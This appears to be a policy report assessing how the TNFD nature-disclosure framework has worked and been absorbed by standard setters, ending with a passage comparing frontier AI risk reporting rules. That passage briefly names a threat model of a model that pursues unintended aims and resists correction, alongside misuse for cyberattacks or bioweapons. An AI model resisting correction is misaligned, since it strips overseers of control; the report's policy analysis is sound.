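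When TNFD launched in June 2021, companies with large biodiversity footprints lost about 0.5% a day relative to companies with small ones, or 1.5% over three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a relative loss of $150 million. In October 2021, when more than 100 governments adopted the Kunming Declaration and committed to agreeing a global plan for biodiversity, the relative loss was 0.38% a day, or 1.14% over three days.

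After the declaration the pattern reversed. From October 2021 to December 2022, shares in companies whose footprints were one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) returned about 2.2% a year more. Garel and colleagues explain both results by arguing that investors began to expect regulation or lawsuits, so they paid less for the exposed shares and demanded a higher return for holding them. The extra return was larger in countries that protected nature poorly, where companies have more new rules to fear. Higher profits did not explain it, since companies with large footprints did not beat earnings forecasts.

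The study has several weak points. On the day TNFD launched, the US government proposed reversing the Trump administration's changes to the Endangered Species Act, and that proposal could have moved the same share prices. The period of higher returns lasted only 15 months. Once the researchers controlled for carbon emissions, the link was similar in size but only marginally significant.

The larger difficulty is that the result is limited evidence about the effects of disclosure, because in June 2021 TNFD had published no recommendations and no company had written a TNFD report. Investors reacted to the prospect of regulation, and the researchers measured footprints with a data provider's model. TCFD expected company reports to help investors set prices, but this evidence is compatible with investors doing so without the reports. Garel and colleagues did not test the final recommendations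 of 2023, because four public drafts had left little in them that was new to investors.

Evidence from ratings is weaker. *Examining ESG Performance Through TNFD‐Aligned Disclosure Practices* (Abdulsalam, Kuruppuarachchi and Roberts, 2026) used a computer to score how closely large American companies' sustainability reports from 2018 to 2023 matched TNFD's framework. Companies with closer matches had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Most of those reports predate the final recommendations, so the study measures a style of reporting more than the effect of TNFD. Rating agencies also rely on company reports, and may reward fuller disclosure regardless of a company's effect on nature. Garel and colleagues found that companies with better environmental scores from the data firm Refinitiv had larger biodiversity footprints, so a higher rating is poor evidence that a company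 does less harm.

### Spending and the state of nature

There is no good evidence that TNFD reporting has changed how much companies invest or improved the condition of any ecosystem. The reports describe useful work, but much of it began before TNFD. Koike found that companies most often reduced harm in their own operations by saving water, for which many already had targets because it cuts costs. Many had also already adopted policies against deforestation.

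Little information is available on what companies spend on nature. In a survey by Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, 72% of companies that disclosed information on biodiversity used TNFD, but companies more often funded biodiversity work from social responsibility budgets than through their main business. In World Benchmarking Alliance's *Forward looking companies are taking first steps towards nature positive future*, only 16 companies count as early movers with a nature transition plan. Even the Swedish energy company Vattenfall, a good example among companies reporting on nature, gives only high-level indications of what it will commit. Companies do invest when nature interrupts production. The chip maker TSMC sped up its spending on water recycling only when Taiwan's drought of 2020–2021 made water scarce, before TNFD had started work.

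In *TNFD Annual Review 2025*, Defra gave the programme five out of five on an indicator of transformational change, a score meaning that substantial evidence suggested such change was likely or already happening. Yet in the same review, Defra was still asking TNFD to find out whether business practices had changed. The achievements listed are mostly new adopters, events and guidance, which are at best steps towards a change in spending.

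Crona and colleagues note that large flows of money into "green" investments have not noticeably reduced environmental damage worldwide. This is a fair warning about the theory behind disclosure, but it is weak evidence against TNFD itself, because the first TNFD-aligned reports are only a few years old and forests and rivers recover slowly. A recovery would also be hard to see in TNFD reports, since the core metrics measure pressure on nature and not its condition.

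### Early climate reports were thin too

Defenders of TNFD can reply that climate reporting began badly and improved. *Analyzing Sustainability Reports Using Natural Language Processing* (2020) cites a 2019 TCFD estimate that only 29% of 1,000 companies made relevant climate disclosures, although that figure came from a keyword search. The average large company covered nearly four times as many of TCFD's items for 2022 as for 2017. A forecast based on the first two or three years of climate reports would have been wrong, so early nature reports may also be a poor guide to later ones.

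Nature reporting shows signs of the same progress. Engageability found that 77 of Switzerland's 100 largest companies reported nature metrics in 2025, up from 56 a year earlier. NEC (2025), a Japanese technology company, used AI to extend the site analysis in its third TNFD report to about 2,000 locations. Both gains are in quantity, and NEC's is self-reported, but we would expect such gains if companies learn with practice.

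The climate precedent is less reassuring about quality. *Empirically assessing corporate adaptation and resilience disclosure using AI* examines how S&P 500 companies report their preparations for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heat. The companies covered only 20% of the indicators, including nearly 40% of those on governance and under 10% of those on metrics, targets and nature risk. EY found a similar pattern for nature. The indicators are a somewhat harsh measure, because many go beyond what TCFD asked for. About half the companies described their climate risk assessments, which TCFD did request.

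Adaptation is also the part of climate reporting that most resembles nature reporting. Flood risk depends on location, and there is no single unit for adding up a company's exposure to drought, fire and storms. Large emitters reported better on cutting emissions, where a common unit exists, and covered 36% of the indicators in a separate assessment. If nature reporting follows the same path as adaptation reporting, companies will fill in more of the template each year but still leave out most of the figures a lender needs to compare them.

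## What pilot users, preparers, investors and critics said

Organisations that tested TNFD's drafts ran into many of the problems that later appeared in company reports, so TNFD had early warning of them. According to TNFD, more than 200 organisations took part in the tests, which ran from July 2022 to June 2023. Partner organisations led many of the trials.

### What the testers did and found

Global Canopy, an environmental non-profit that helped found TNFD, ran the first trial, on palm oil, with Singapore's central bank. According to Global Canopy's *Define, align & close data gaps* (2022), six financial institutions and four companies tried the March 2022 draft. They wanted a clearer distinction between "nature" and "biodiversity" and advice on how much to cover in a first report. They also asked how to handle missing location data, since legal barriers and long supply chains made it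 hard to establish where assets were.

UNEP FI, the UN Environment Programme's network of financial institutions, is another of TNFD's founders. Its *Unboxing nature-related risks* (2023) draws on trials with more than 40 banks, insurers and investors. Manifest's *Pilot test shows TNFD requires further guidance* (2023) reports that these testers had too little guidance to produce a robust report, and that many banks needed better IT systems to process maps and images. Institutions with no experience of assessing climate risk needed more resources to measure their effects on nature. This suggests that climate work gave the others a head start, which gives some support to reusing the template.

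WBCSD ran a trial with 23 large companies, including BP, Shell and Procter & Gamble. The consultancy PwC, which has a seat on the taskforce, first compared each company's published reports with the June 2022 draft. The companies voted for the topics they found hardest, read the guidance on them, applied it to their own businesses where they could, and discussed the results in workshops. A company could therefore take part without writing a full set of disclosures.

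The 23 companies felt most confident about governance and least confident about strategy, and most had not started on nature scenarios. They could locate their own sites but struggled to locate their suppliers, which number more than 100,000 in some value chains. Two years later, TNFD's count of published reports showed much the same order of difficulty, so more guidance had not removed the main obstacles.

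### What changed between drafts

TNFD presented the drafting as an open process shaped by feedback. Some changes are easy to trace to that feedback. Deloitte's *From measurement to action* links the revised approach to scoping and the Locate phase to pilot feedback. *TNFD launches final beta framework*, from the ecologists' professional body CIEEM, attributes the March 2023 LEAP updates to testers and other market participants. Other changes moved the text in the direction testers wanted, but the drafts don't give TNFD's reasons for them.

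| Testers' difficulty | What TNFD did |
|---|---|
| Knowing where to start in a large business | Rewrote the scoping questions. In the final text it also moved screening by activity from the last step of Locate to the second. |
| Finding suppliers' locations | The March 2023 draft asked for them "where relevant" and the final text asks for them "where possible". |
| Having no single unit | Divided its metrics into a small core and a longer optional list |
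| Running nature scenarios | Published draft guidance and a toolkit in March 2023 |
| Protecting commercially sensitive data | Allowed companies to leave out sensitive metrics |
| Deciding what is material | Declined to set a numerical threshold |

Moving the screening step earlier saved a lot of work. Under the March 2023 draft, a retailer with 2,000 shops would have mapped all of them before asking which activities mattered. Under the final version, the retailer first drops the activities that probably have little effect on nature.

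The number of recommended disclosures also fell from 15 to 14 in March 2023 (IR Impact, *TNFD launches final beta version of nature-related risk-management framework*, 2023). The November 2022 draft had included a disclosure on how a company locates the sources of its inputs, which TNFD replaced with the broader item on identifying issues in the value chain. Under the earlier wording, a chocolate maker that relies on national averages would have had to explain how it tries to find the farms that supply it. The change made reporting easier, but it removed a question that would have exposed a common gap in what companies know about where their inputs come from.

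### What users thought of LEAP, and what it cost them

Of the 850 responses to TNFD's 2025 survey, 460 came from companies, 237 from financial institutions and 153 from service providers such as consultants. Far fewer respondents answered the detailed questions, with 168 answering those on LEAP. Between 59% and 78% of these agreed with each of four statements, for example that LEAP had improved conversations about nature inside the organisation, and fewer than one in ten disagreed with any of them.

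These results probably make LEAP look better than it is. TNFD wrote the questions, all four statements were favourable, and a company that gave up on LEAP halfway had little reason to reply. The answers are better evidence that committed users found the process educational than that a typical company would.

The survey also asked how many full-time staff, or the equivalent in part-time hours, had worked on nature reporting over the previous year.

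| Staff | Companies (166) | Financial institutions (57) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 43% | 33% |
| 3–5 | 34% | 40% |
| 6–20 | 16% | 19% |
| 21 or more | 7% | 7% |

If one employee costs $100,000 a year, a team of three to five costs $300,000 to $500,000, before any spending on consultants, data or site surveys. That is a small sum for a multinational but a large one for a company with 200 staff. TNFD also asked about total costs, but so many respondents declined to answer that it drew no conclusions. A government considering making the framework compulsory therefore has favourable opinions of its benefits but almost no evidence on its cost.

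### Small suppliers

Some of the work of TNFD reporting falls on firms that never chose to use the framework. In *TNFD Annual Review 2025*, Defra records that some small and medium-sized firms struggled to meet their corporate clients' requests for information, and that TNFD had not sufficiently accounted for their needs in the design phase. This criticism is more credible because Defra funds TNFD and praises it elsewhere in the review. TNFD had expected small firms to use LEAP themselves, but it gave less thought to what larger customers would ask of them.

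The farmers' cooperative that supplies the hypothetical drinks maker might sell sugar to four companies, each with its own annual questionnaire on water, soil and pesticides. If each questionnaire takes five working days, the cooperative spends 20 days a year on them. The trader who mixes sugar from unknown farms may get no questionnaire, because the drinks maker uses a regional average for that sugar. The supplier that is easier to trace then has more reporting work, so the cooperative would save time by becoming harder to trace.

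Small suppliers also have less bargaining power. Defra notes that they tend to be more exposed to nature risks than large companies, which can switch to other suppliers. TNFD responded by preparing a LEAP toolkit for small firms and looking for partners to train them. This support should help a small firm assess its own risks, but the cooperative would still have to answer four questionnaires unless its customers agreed to accept the same answers.

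### Feasible metrics and reported metrics

TNFD asked companies which of its metrics they found feasible to report. It compared the answers from 169 respondents with data on what companies publish, including data from Bloomberg.

| Metric | Called it feasible or very feasible | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 83% | 45% |
| Water | 77% | 41% |
| Change in land use | About half | Under 10% |

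The two columns describe different groups, and the respondents were probably better prepared than the average company in Bloomberg's data. The water figures also differ in scope, because TNFD's metric covers water from areas of scarcity while Bloomberg counts water figures in general. Even so, the gap is much wider for land, where the share of companies reporting is about a fifth at most of the share of respondents that called it feasible, compared with more than half for waste.

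The difference comes from the records companies already keep. The drinks maker can total its waste from its contractor's invoices. To report changes in land use, it has to pick a starting year, find out which fields were forest or grassland then, and decide whether to count its suppliers' land. TNFD expects satellite mapping to make this easier. It probably will for a company's own sites and for farms it can identify, but not for the trader's sugar, because the drinks maker can't identify the farms that grew it.

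Only about 40% of respondents thought they could report the condition of ecosystems or the extinction risk of species. Both were placeholders in TNFD's list. On 13 October 2026 the Nature Positive Initiative, a coalition of 27 core member organisations, published a common set of measures to fill this gap. Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched* describes a two-year process in which more than 500 experts and practitioners reduced over 600 existing metrics to four indicators:

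- the extent of an ecosystem
- its condition
- the extinction risk of species
- the size of species populations

Twenty-nine companies tested the indicators at more than 50 sites in 23 countries, and the indicators are now part of TNFD's framework. They should show whether a wetland beside a factory is recovering, which TNFD's measures of pressure cannot. But the cause of a change would still be hard to identify. If fish disappear from the river below the drinks maker's dry plant, the cause might be the plant, the farms upstream or a drought. The four indicators also don't provide a single unit of measurement, and most companies have not yet had a reporting cycle to use them in. Survey respondents rated the remaining placeholder, on invasive species, the hardest, with 27% calling it feasible.

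### What investors wanted and what they used

The magazine *Responsible Investor* surveyed 100 investors in June 2025, and TNFD published the results in its status report. Of those surveyed, 98% were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of nature loss on financial markets, and 79% had used TNFD to assess their portfolios or were considering it. More than three-quarters thought mandatory disclosure would help them.

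In TNFD's own survey on the usefulness of the first company reports, more than half of the 118 respondents rated them valuable for guiding risk management. At most a third rated them valuable for building portfolios, allocating capital, choosing asset managers or assessing returns. TCFD's theory was that disclosure would change where money goes, but so far the reports seem to have helped risk managers more than the people who decide what to buy. Lack of detail could explain this, since a fund manager choosing between two breweries needs comparable figures, while a risk manager can use a report to find out which questions to ask.

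By 2026 all the investors surveyed said they were concerned, and 59% ranked nature among their three most important sustainability topics, according to Sustainability Online. Seventy per cent of respondents supported greater certainty through mandatory reporting requirements. The unanimous concern suggests that the survey reached people already interested in the subject. The question also paired mandatory rules with "greater certainty", which few people would oppose, and investors pay little of the cost of reporting directly. Still, the demand for rules is consistent with the low ratings of voluntary reports, and investor groups have taken it to the ISSB.

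On the investor side, the Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Feedback on TNFD v0.4 beta framework consultation* (2023) asked for extra sector guidance to cover only the pressures on nature that are material in each sector.

### Civil society's objections and TNFD's replies

Campaigners objected to TNFD's work from its first draft onwards. In May 2022, 28 organisations and networks wrote to the taskforce about that draft, according to Forests & Finance, and 48 signed another letter that October. By May 2023 there were 62 signatories. The table lists their main objections and TNFD's response.

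| Objection | TNFD's reply or change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Only companies sit on the taskforce | Held dialogues with Indigenous representatives and campaigners, and promised to publish comments on the last draft | All 40 members still came from companies and financial institutions in 2025 |
| The early drafts did not require companies to report harm to nature and people | Added an item on impacts, renamed the risk pillar, and asked for harm and benefit to be reported separately | Financial materiality stayed the baseline |
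| Companies need not report complaints or lobbying | The final text covers lobbying, complaint channels, lawsuits and formal cases under the OECD's guidelines | Campaigners wanted allegations reported too |
| Vague reports would help companies with greenwashing, meaning misleading claims about their environmental record | Added priority locations, and explanations for missing core metrics | No independent check on the reports |

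The critics had more influence on the earlier drafts than their later statements suggest. An annex to TNFD's *Societal dimensions of nature-related risk management and disclosure* (2022) sets out feedback from Indigenous representatives, campaigners, companies and others beside the changes the taskforce had made, including the item on impacts, and then lists 13 further requests. At least three of these, on the total area a company uses, lawsuits and lobbying, reached the final text in some form. Others, such as independent verification and the names of affected communities, did not become core metrics or recommended disclosures. TNFD's general reply was that a framework for risk management and disclosure could not fully address human rights and social justice.

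On membership, TNFD can also point out that it takes no money from companies, including those on the taskforce. That answers a charge of paid influence, but not the campaigners' main objection. In a statement published by Forests & Finance, Danielle van Oijen of Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, compared TNFD to a government asking 40 corporations to write their own regulations. The comparison overstates TNFD's power, since its recommendations are voluntary, but it becomes fairer as governments and standard setters draw on the text, as TNFD always hoped they would.

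By TNFD's own reasoning, complaints are its hardest omission to defend. In Forests & Finance's *"profound concern" that TNFD will assist greenwashing*, Karen Vermeer of the Environmental Paper Network argued that investors should also be wary, because they would not learn whether a company faced complaints about environmental abuse. If impacts tend to become risks to the company, as TNFD argues, an allegation from a village whose wells have run dry is an early sign of financial risk, and a lender would want to know about it before it reached a court. Companies can reply that some allegations are false and that publishing them could be unfair. A rule could address this by requiring companies to disclose the number and subject of complaints, along with their response.

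Forests & Finance's *The TNFD shows that global corporations will not solve the biodiversity crisis* (2023) also warns that putting a price on nature risk could hurt poorer countries. A bank that charges more for loans to businesses near threatened forests will charge more in the countries that still have large forests. The signatories cited academic research on this and complained that the TNFD had not responded to it.

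In 2024, signatories including the Indigenous Environmental Network filed a complaint accusing the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) of breaching its own policies by backing TNFD. According to Counterview (2025), UNEP turned it down the following February in a short email that pointed the campaigners to a pamphlet for banks. In BankTrack's *TNFD sets an alarming precedent on the UN defending corporate power* (2025), the complainants asked UNEP to reverse the decision and investigate. UNEP gave no formal assessment, so the dismissal is not evidence for or against their criticisms of TNFD's text.

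The charge of greenwashing depends on whether outsiders can check what companies publish. Shona Hawkes of Rainforest Action Network, quoted by The Canary, said the final recommendations allowed reporting so general that nobody could compare it with conditions on the ground. That is true of many reports, including those that name only a country or region, but Kao used the same framework to publish its list of palm oil mills, which campaigners can check. TNFD cannot require a list like Kao's or send in an auditor, so any such duty would have to come from regulators and standard setters.

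## What standard setters did with the framework

Governments that want to require companies to report on nature usually start from a standard setter's text. Standard setters have now gone through TNFD's recommendations item by item, and their choices are the closest thing to an expert review of reusing the climate disclosure template for nature.

ISSB did the most detailed work. Its own standards already use the four pillars, and it signed an agreement with TNFD in April 2025 to share research, so its acceptance of the pillars is weak evidence that they can be reused. Its treatment of the nature content is more informative.

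### What the existing standards already cover

ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers all sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's prospects, and IFRS S2 covers climate. According to ISSB's *Cover note* (2026), S2 repeats most of S1's requirements on governance, strategy and risk management with climate named explicitly, and adds some climate-specific ones.

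S1 is in effect the four-pillar template without a specified topic. A company that applies it must already report a drought that threatens one of its plants, if the information is material. ISSB therefore asked which "incremental" requirements nature needs on top of S1, rather than whether the pillars suit nature. These additions give a rough measure of fit, the second test of portability, because each marks a place where ISSB thought S1 alone was not enough for nature.

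### From research to a published draft

ISSB began its research in July 2024. In November 2025 it decided to write additional requirements on nature, drawing on TNFD's framework. This moved the development of TNFD's ideas to a body that writes only for investors. According to ISSB, TNFD responded that it would finish the technical work in progress by the third quarter of 2026 and then pause. Emmanuel Faber, ISSB's chair, encouraged companies to keep using TNFD in the meantime.

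The ISSB skipped the discussion paper that can precede a draft and settled the content in six public meetings between January and June 2026. Its *Due process steps and permission to ballot* (2026) reports that it consulted more than 150 stakeholders in those months, including investors, national standard setters and representatives of Indigenous Peoples. It held no public hearings. On 21 July all 12 members agreed that the staff could prepare the draft for a formal vote. The ISSB recorded that no member planned to dissent, and set a 120-day comment period.

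In a June speech, ISSB vice-chair Sue Lloyd gave October 2026, the month of the UN biodiversity summit COP17, as the target for publishing the draft (ISSB, 2026). By November the accountants' institute ICAEW was telling its members that ISSB had published the proposals and asking for their views by 18 December (*Two weeks to feedback on ISSB plans to improve nature disclosures*, 2026). If the draft came out in October, the 120-day comment period ends between 29 January and 28 February 2027. The decisions behind the draft are tentative until ISSB votes on a final text.

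### Which parts ISSB took

| TNFD element | What ISSB decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of nature in one framework | Cover all nature-related risks and opportunities, not selected topics | Kept |
| The board's and management's roles (Governance A and B) | Add no requirement, since S1 has general ones | Left to S1 |
| Human rights and engagement (Governance C) | Give guidance on how relations with communities create risks and opportunities; require a company to identify the types of group covered, if material | Narrowed |
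| Effects on strategy, including transition plans (Strategy B) | Require a company to describe its response, whether or not it is part of a transition plan | Kept |
| Scenarios (Strategy C) | Require scenario analysis as the basis for reporting on resilience | Strengthened |
| Priority locations (Strategy D) | Give guidance on when location matters and how much detail to report | Narrowed |
| LEAP | Note that it might be relevant | Optional |
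| The 14 core metrics | Require figures on exposure to risks and alignment with opportunities; let companies consult the others | Mostly optional |
| Targets (Metrics and targets C) | Give guidance on scope and location; require a company to say whether and how law or regulation informed a target | Narrowed |
| Dependencies and impacts as subjects in their own right | Cover them as sources of risk and opportunity | Dropped |

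The two governance items are among the easiest for companies to fill in, and ISSB saw no need to add to them for nature. Its additions cover locations, scenarios, strategy and targets, where TNFD also had to do most of its rewriting, so two groups with different aims found the template incomplete in much the same places.

#### Location

A company would have to disclose the amount and percentage of its assets or business activities that are vulnerable to the nature-related risks it has identified, and the same for opportunities. The staff based this on TNFD's core metrics for assets and revenue exposed to risk, according to ISSB's *Consideration of the TNFD framework in standard-setting on nature-related disclosures* (2026). The invented drinks maker could report that a plant that brings in $60 million, half the company's revenue, is vulnerable to drought.

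A lender can see from that figure how much of the business is exposed, but not which river to look up. For that, the lender depends on guidance meant to help companies choose a suitable level of detail. The same staff paper describes an earlier recommendation to require companies to consider location and disclose location-specific information. In April 2026 the board chose guidance for both points and kept the requirement only for the exposure figures. It also softened that requirement, so that a company uses the reasonable and supportable information it can obtain without undue cost or effort. The drinks maker could therefore probably leave the trader's untraceable sugar out of its percentage.

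#### LEAP

ISSB decided that its text would name a specific version of LEAP and describe how it might help a company locate its contact with nature, evaluate its dependencies and impacts, and assess the resulting risks and opportunities. The description omits the fourth phase, Prepare, probably because ISSB's own text would govern what a company reports. A company can comply without using LEAP. A company that does use it does so to find risks and opportunities for investors, so the component that applies the impact test (E4) has no separate role.

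#### Scenario analysis

ISSB decided to require scenario analysis as the basis for reporting on resilience, although Ciftci and Pollard had found nature scenarios in only about a quarter of the TNFD reports they collected. It followed the approach of S2, where a company's effort depends partly on its skills and resources. It also wanted to emphasise that nature scenario analysis would be more specific to particular places and assets than climate analysis is.

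When a company uses scenarios to judge how large or likely a risk is, it would also have to disclose its inputs, its main assumptions and the part of the business it examined. This should help with one weakness in current reports, in which managers call their strategy resilient without showing how they know. It will not make companies' disclosures comparable, since each company still chooses its own scenario.

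#### Metrics

Under TNFD, a company reports 14 core metrics or explains why not. Under ISSB's proposals, it must first consider the SASB Standards, industry-specific measures that ISSB took over. It may then consider TNFD's metrics if they serve S1's purpose and do not conflict with ISSB's own texts. Eleven of ISSB's 12 members supported this in June (ISSB, 2026). ISSB also kept S1's reference to older guidance from the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, so TNFD's metrics would be one of several optional sources.

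The SASB route can still yield useful figures. The SASB standard for soft drinks has a metric for total water withdrawn and the percentage that comes from areas of high water stress. The drinks maker would report 2 million cubic metres, 50% of it from such areas, which is much more informative than the total alone. If it then moved production to the dry plant, the percentage would rise to 75%. This works because SASB has a water metric for that industry. A company whose main effect on nature falls outside its industry's list would have no equivalent figure to consider.

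ISSB therefore required none of TNFD's nine measures of pressure on nature from every company. Its members may have thought industry-specific measures more useful to investors, and ISSB is revising the industry-based SASB Standards in a separate project. Whatever the reason, ISSB is a second expert body that has looked for measures of nature every company should report, and the ones it required are amounts and percentages of the business, not quantities of land, water or pollution.

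### How writing for investors filters out impacts

S1 requires a company to identify the risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, meaning its cash flows, its access to finance and the cost of that finance. The company must then disclose the information about them that is material to investors. S1 covers an impact on nature only if the impact leads to such a risk or opportunity.

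The risk of drought at the drinks maker's dry plant easily passes both filters, but the harm to the village's wells may not. If managers expect the village to challenge the plant's licence, the wells belong in the report as part of the licence risk. If they judge the village too poor or badly organised to do so, they can leave the wells out. Investors are therefore less likely to read about the same harm when the people affected are weaker.

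The wet plant, a priority location only because of the marsh nearby, also needs no disclosure under the ISSB's approach. The ISSB has no separate category for sensitive places, and a company has nothing to disclose about a site that poses no risk to its prospects.

ISSB takes the same approach to communities. Its guidance would explain how a company's dealings with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people can create risks or help the company respond to risks. Governance C also covers human rights policies and the board's oversight of them, but ISSB's list of decisions contains no requirement on either.

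TNFD left the choice of materiality test open, so ISSB could apply the financial test alone and still describe its work as drawing on the framework. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that Lloyd called TNFD's "materiality agnostic" starting point an opportunity for the board. The campaigners who had objected to financial materiality as the baseline were right that it could lead to this result.

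### The argument over a voluntary text

In April 2026 ISSB chose to publish its requirements as an IFRS Practice Statement, a document that a company can ignore and still claim to comply with ISSB's standards. ISSB's *Form of standard-setting* (2026) compares four options:

- add the material to S1
- add it to S2
- write a new standard
- write a Practice Statement

An advisory forum of national and regional standard setters had discussed the question in March. A few members thought S2 was the wrong place, because much of nature has little to do with climate. Some favoured a separate document to signal that nature matters. Two worried that this would lead companies to report on nature separately from everything else.

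ISSB chose the lighter form mainly because companies and governments are still putting S1 and S2 into practice, and new mandatory content would have changed the rules while they did so. ISSB's *The proposed way forward for nature* also lists avoiding overload and keeping open the path to a future standard as reasons. The staff pointed out that any government could make the Practice Statement compulsory in its own country. Voluntary standards are rare at the IFRS Foundation, which oversees ISSB, and one forum member thought that adding another might confuse people about which rules form the global minimum.

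XBRL International, which promotes digital business reporting, records that the decision caused controversy and that environmental groups including WWF International and Conservation International objected, wanting a mandatory standard. ISSB's own staff paper contains much of the case for one. Staff accept that mandatory rules would produce comparable information, and that voluntary ones may make it less certain that companies will provide it. Some forum members added that a mandatory text would bring useful information to investors sooner. Most investors in TNFD's latest survey had also backed mandatory reporting.

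Faber answered that "providing material nature-related disclosures is not optional", because S1 already requires them. This is correct, but it doesn't settle how companies should report. According to the staff paper, a company could apply S1 without looking at the Practice Statement, even when reporting on nature. Two drinks makers could then both comply, one by publishing scenario analysis and exposure figures and the other by writing a paragraph about water. The companies that choose fuller reports will probably resemble TNFD's volunteers, so lenders may keep getting thin reports from the companies where they most need better ones.

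A commentator quoted in IPE's report on the April decision objected from the other side, arguing that pension trustees should focus more on understanding and managing their exposure to nature and less on public reporting. This is a fair point for a small pension fund with few staff, but the fund can only understand its exposure if the companies it invests in publish theirs.

The Practice Statement would be tougher than TNFD in one respect. A company can appear in TNFD's count of reporters after covering a single item, but it could claim compliance with the Practice Statement only if it met all the requirements in that document and in ISSB's standards. As under S1, a company could withhold information that the law forbids it to publish and commercially sensitive information about opportunities, but it could not use commercial sensitivity as a reason to withhold information about risks.

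The choice of form is little evidence of whether TNFD's content was good enough, because the staff paper states that the content would have been the same under all four options. It does show a practical limit on reuse. Nature came before the ISSB less than three years after the climate standard, while the same companies and regulators were still learning to use that standard, and it got a weaker legal status as a result. Any later subject would also have to wait behind earlier ones.

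### Standards that require impacts

The EU's reporting standards (ESRS) show that the four pillars can hold information on impacts if the rule-maker requires it. The 2023 version arranges its general disclosures under four similar headings and uses both tests of materiality, so companies must report a matter that passes either one. Under its biodiversity standard, the drinks maker would list its material sites and identify any activities that harm sensitive areas nearby. It could find these using the first three phases of LEAP, which ISSB also picked out. The EU has since cut back the rules. In December 2025 EFRAG proposed removing 61% of the mandatory data points. The impact test remains, but EU legislators agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which leaves far fewer companies covered.

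GRI goes further on impacts and does not use the four pillars. Its standard *GRI 101: Biodiversity* (2024), which took effect in January 2026, has eight disclosures that start from the company's most significant effects on biodiversity. The company reports the location and size of the sites concerned, its activities there, and changes in the condition of the ecosystem. It also lists the ecosystem services it affects and the people who benefit from them, so if the dry plant is one of those sites, the company reports the village's wells whether or not they threaten its licence. GRI's standards are voluntary unless a government or stock exchange requires them. Its approach suggests that the pillars are useful mainly for explaining how a company manages an issue, and that starting with places and effects may be better for readers who want to know about the harm itself.

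### A third taskforce

A third group, the Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD), has taken up the four pillars for social issues. It launched in September 2024 and, like TNFD, covers impacts and dependencies as well as risks and opportunities. At launch, it planned to have a first version of its framework ready by the end of 2026. Companies have not yet had time to complete a reporting cycle with a finished framework, so TISFD is evidence that the template appeals to people who design disclosure rules, but not yet that it works for a third subject.

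The financial filter will also suit inequality less well than it suited nature. A drinks maker that overdraws a river may eventually lose its own water supply, whereas low wages can raise a company's profits for years. A report that covers only the company's prospects could therefore show the harm to its workers as a saving.

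## How reporting on frontier AI risk differs from reporting on climate and nature

The template could also be applied to frontier AI risk, which is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

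Frontier AI could cause severe harm in several ways. Someone could misuse a model to attack a hospital's computers or to get help making a biological weapon. A developer could lose control of a model that pursues aims nobody intended and resists correction. A model could also fail, for example by giving bad instructions to power grid operators. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the state's frontier AI law, treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

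Most of the people harmed would have no connection with the developer, like the almond grower's neighbour who loses cherries. But the bees have already declined in many places, whereas most severe AI harms have not happened yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that there is therefore no record from which to calculate their likelihood. They rely on a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changes. These are informed guesses, and the survey's examples of a catastrophe ranged from $100 billion in losses to a million deaths.

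### What developers must publish

Frontier developers produce two main documents. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. A model report, also called a system card, describes one model's capabilities in tests, the risks the developer found and the safeguards it added. Three sets of rules on severe risks from advanced models now shape these documents, as does a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies in general.

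| Rules | Who reports | To whom | How often | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office | Before each model goes on the market; risks reassessed at least every 12 months; serious incidents as they occur | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Before each new model; framework updated every year; incidents within 15 days | The framework and the model reports |
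| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | The public and the state's Department of Financial Services | Frameworks kept in force; incidents as they occur | Risk management documents |
| G7/OECD Hiroshima framework | Volunteers | The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | At least every 12 months | The whole report |

Signing the voluntary EU Code is one way for providers of the most advanced models to show that they manage "systemic" risks, as the AI Act requires. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, and notes that this chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The main duty described in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is to send the AI Office a report, before placing a model on the market,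 on how the signatory identified and analysed the model's risks. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the published summary can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access to a model or its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

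California relies more on the public. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties: publish a framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The risk assessments cover models that a developer uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. No investor-focused climate or nature rule has a close equivalent, because a company's emissions don't depend on whether it has launched a product.

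New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue threshold now also matches California's. But a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the duties may become more detailed than those in the Act.

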